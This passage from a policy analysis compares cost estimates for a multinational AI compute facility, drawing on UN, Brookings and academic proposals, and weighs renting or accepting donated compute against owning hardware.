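*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3–5 billion and 130–180 megawatts of grid power. The middle budget above is $8.2 billion before extra security, and its chips would draw about 260 megawatts with cooling. The paper's lower figures fit H100s better than Blackwells, and combining them with Blackwell performance would overstate the facility's performance for its price by a factor of about 2.5. For a gigawatt facility, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026)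 gives $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate, which is very close to the budget here. This agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on Epoch AI and Nvidia.

Belfield looks further ahead, to a project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. He describes a possible training run of 10²⁹ operations in 2030 at a 5-gigawatt site, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. At Epoch AI's rate, 5 gigawatts would cost $190 billion, or $3.8 billion a year from each of ten members for the capital alone. Belfield would start with a pilot project and increase the investment according to its results. Members would then also know actual prices before making the largest payments.

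The UN's sum is much smaller. The Secretary-General proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion to help countries with almost no AI capacity over two to four years. The fund would pay for skills, data and models as well as computing, and the UN report doesn't show how much computing the sum is meant to cover. If it all went to computing, $1 billion would pay for about two machines of Isambard-AI's size for five years, and $3 billion for about six.

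The UN counts 92 vulnerable states (least developed, landlocked developing and small island countries). If all of them took part and a third of the fund went to computing, each would get $3.6–11 million. That could buy a useful amount of cloud time, but a usable national model costs $8–14 million, so few of them could train one. The plan sensibly has the poorest countries begin with minimal local equipment, cloud services and existing models.

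Tan and colleagues want to start smaller still. They think ten people could build a first product in three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours, which they price at $150,000. That is equal to 46 chips running continuously for the three months. At the October 2026 market rate, the same hours would cost about $274,000, still less than the team's salaries. A pilot of this size can show whether the members work well together, but not whether they could run a large site.

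Brookings, a US research institute, doubts that any coalition of mid-sized powers could match American companies' spending dollar for dollar. The budgets support this view, since $47 billion over five years is about 6% of what the five largest cloud companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. But Brookings also thinks scattered national projects costing a few billion each are unlikely to make much difference, which is an argument for pooling the money for a narrower goal.

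### Why not rent, or accept donations?

A joint body could avoid most of this expense by renting. It could also start within weeks, move to better chips when they appeared, and stop if members lost interest. Donated computing would be cheaper still. The UN report suggests that companies could provide services such as computing credits at cost or below the market price in return for access to new markets and talent.

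These are good reasons to rent for a pilot or for training students. For steady use over five years, owning costs less than October's market rents once occupancy passes roughly 60%. Renting a gigawatt's worth of chips at $2.74 per H100-hour would cost $28 billion a year, three times the yearly cost of owning the site, but nobody would pay that rate for so many chips. Anthropic's TPU lease, for more than a gigawatt, costs about $8 billion a year before buildings and electricity. A joint body with a long contract might therefore pay little more than an owner would, so cost alone doesn't settle whether to rent or own.

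Control is the stronger argument for buying. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their partnership could begin with rented computing but warn that renting creates vulnerabilities over time. A foreign provider could expose the members' data and algorithms, manipulate a model or cut off access in a political crisis. Donations are riskier because a donor can withdraw them more easily than a provider can break a rental contract. They also create a conflict of interest for safety work, since an evaluator that relies on a developer's donated chips will find it harder to publish unfavorable findings about that developer's models.

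Members that own their machine will probably still depend on the same American suppliers for replacement chips. They also bear the risk of idle capacity. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest renting out whatever the laboratory doesn't need, which would have earned a lot when compute was scarce in late 2026 but would earn much less in a glut. A cautious joint body could rent compute for the first year or two, measure how many hours its users need, and order its own machine once that number is steady.
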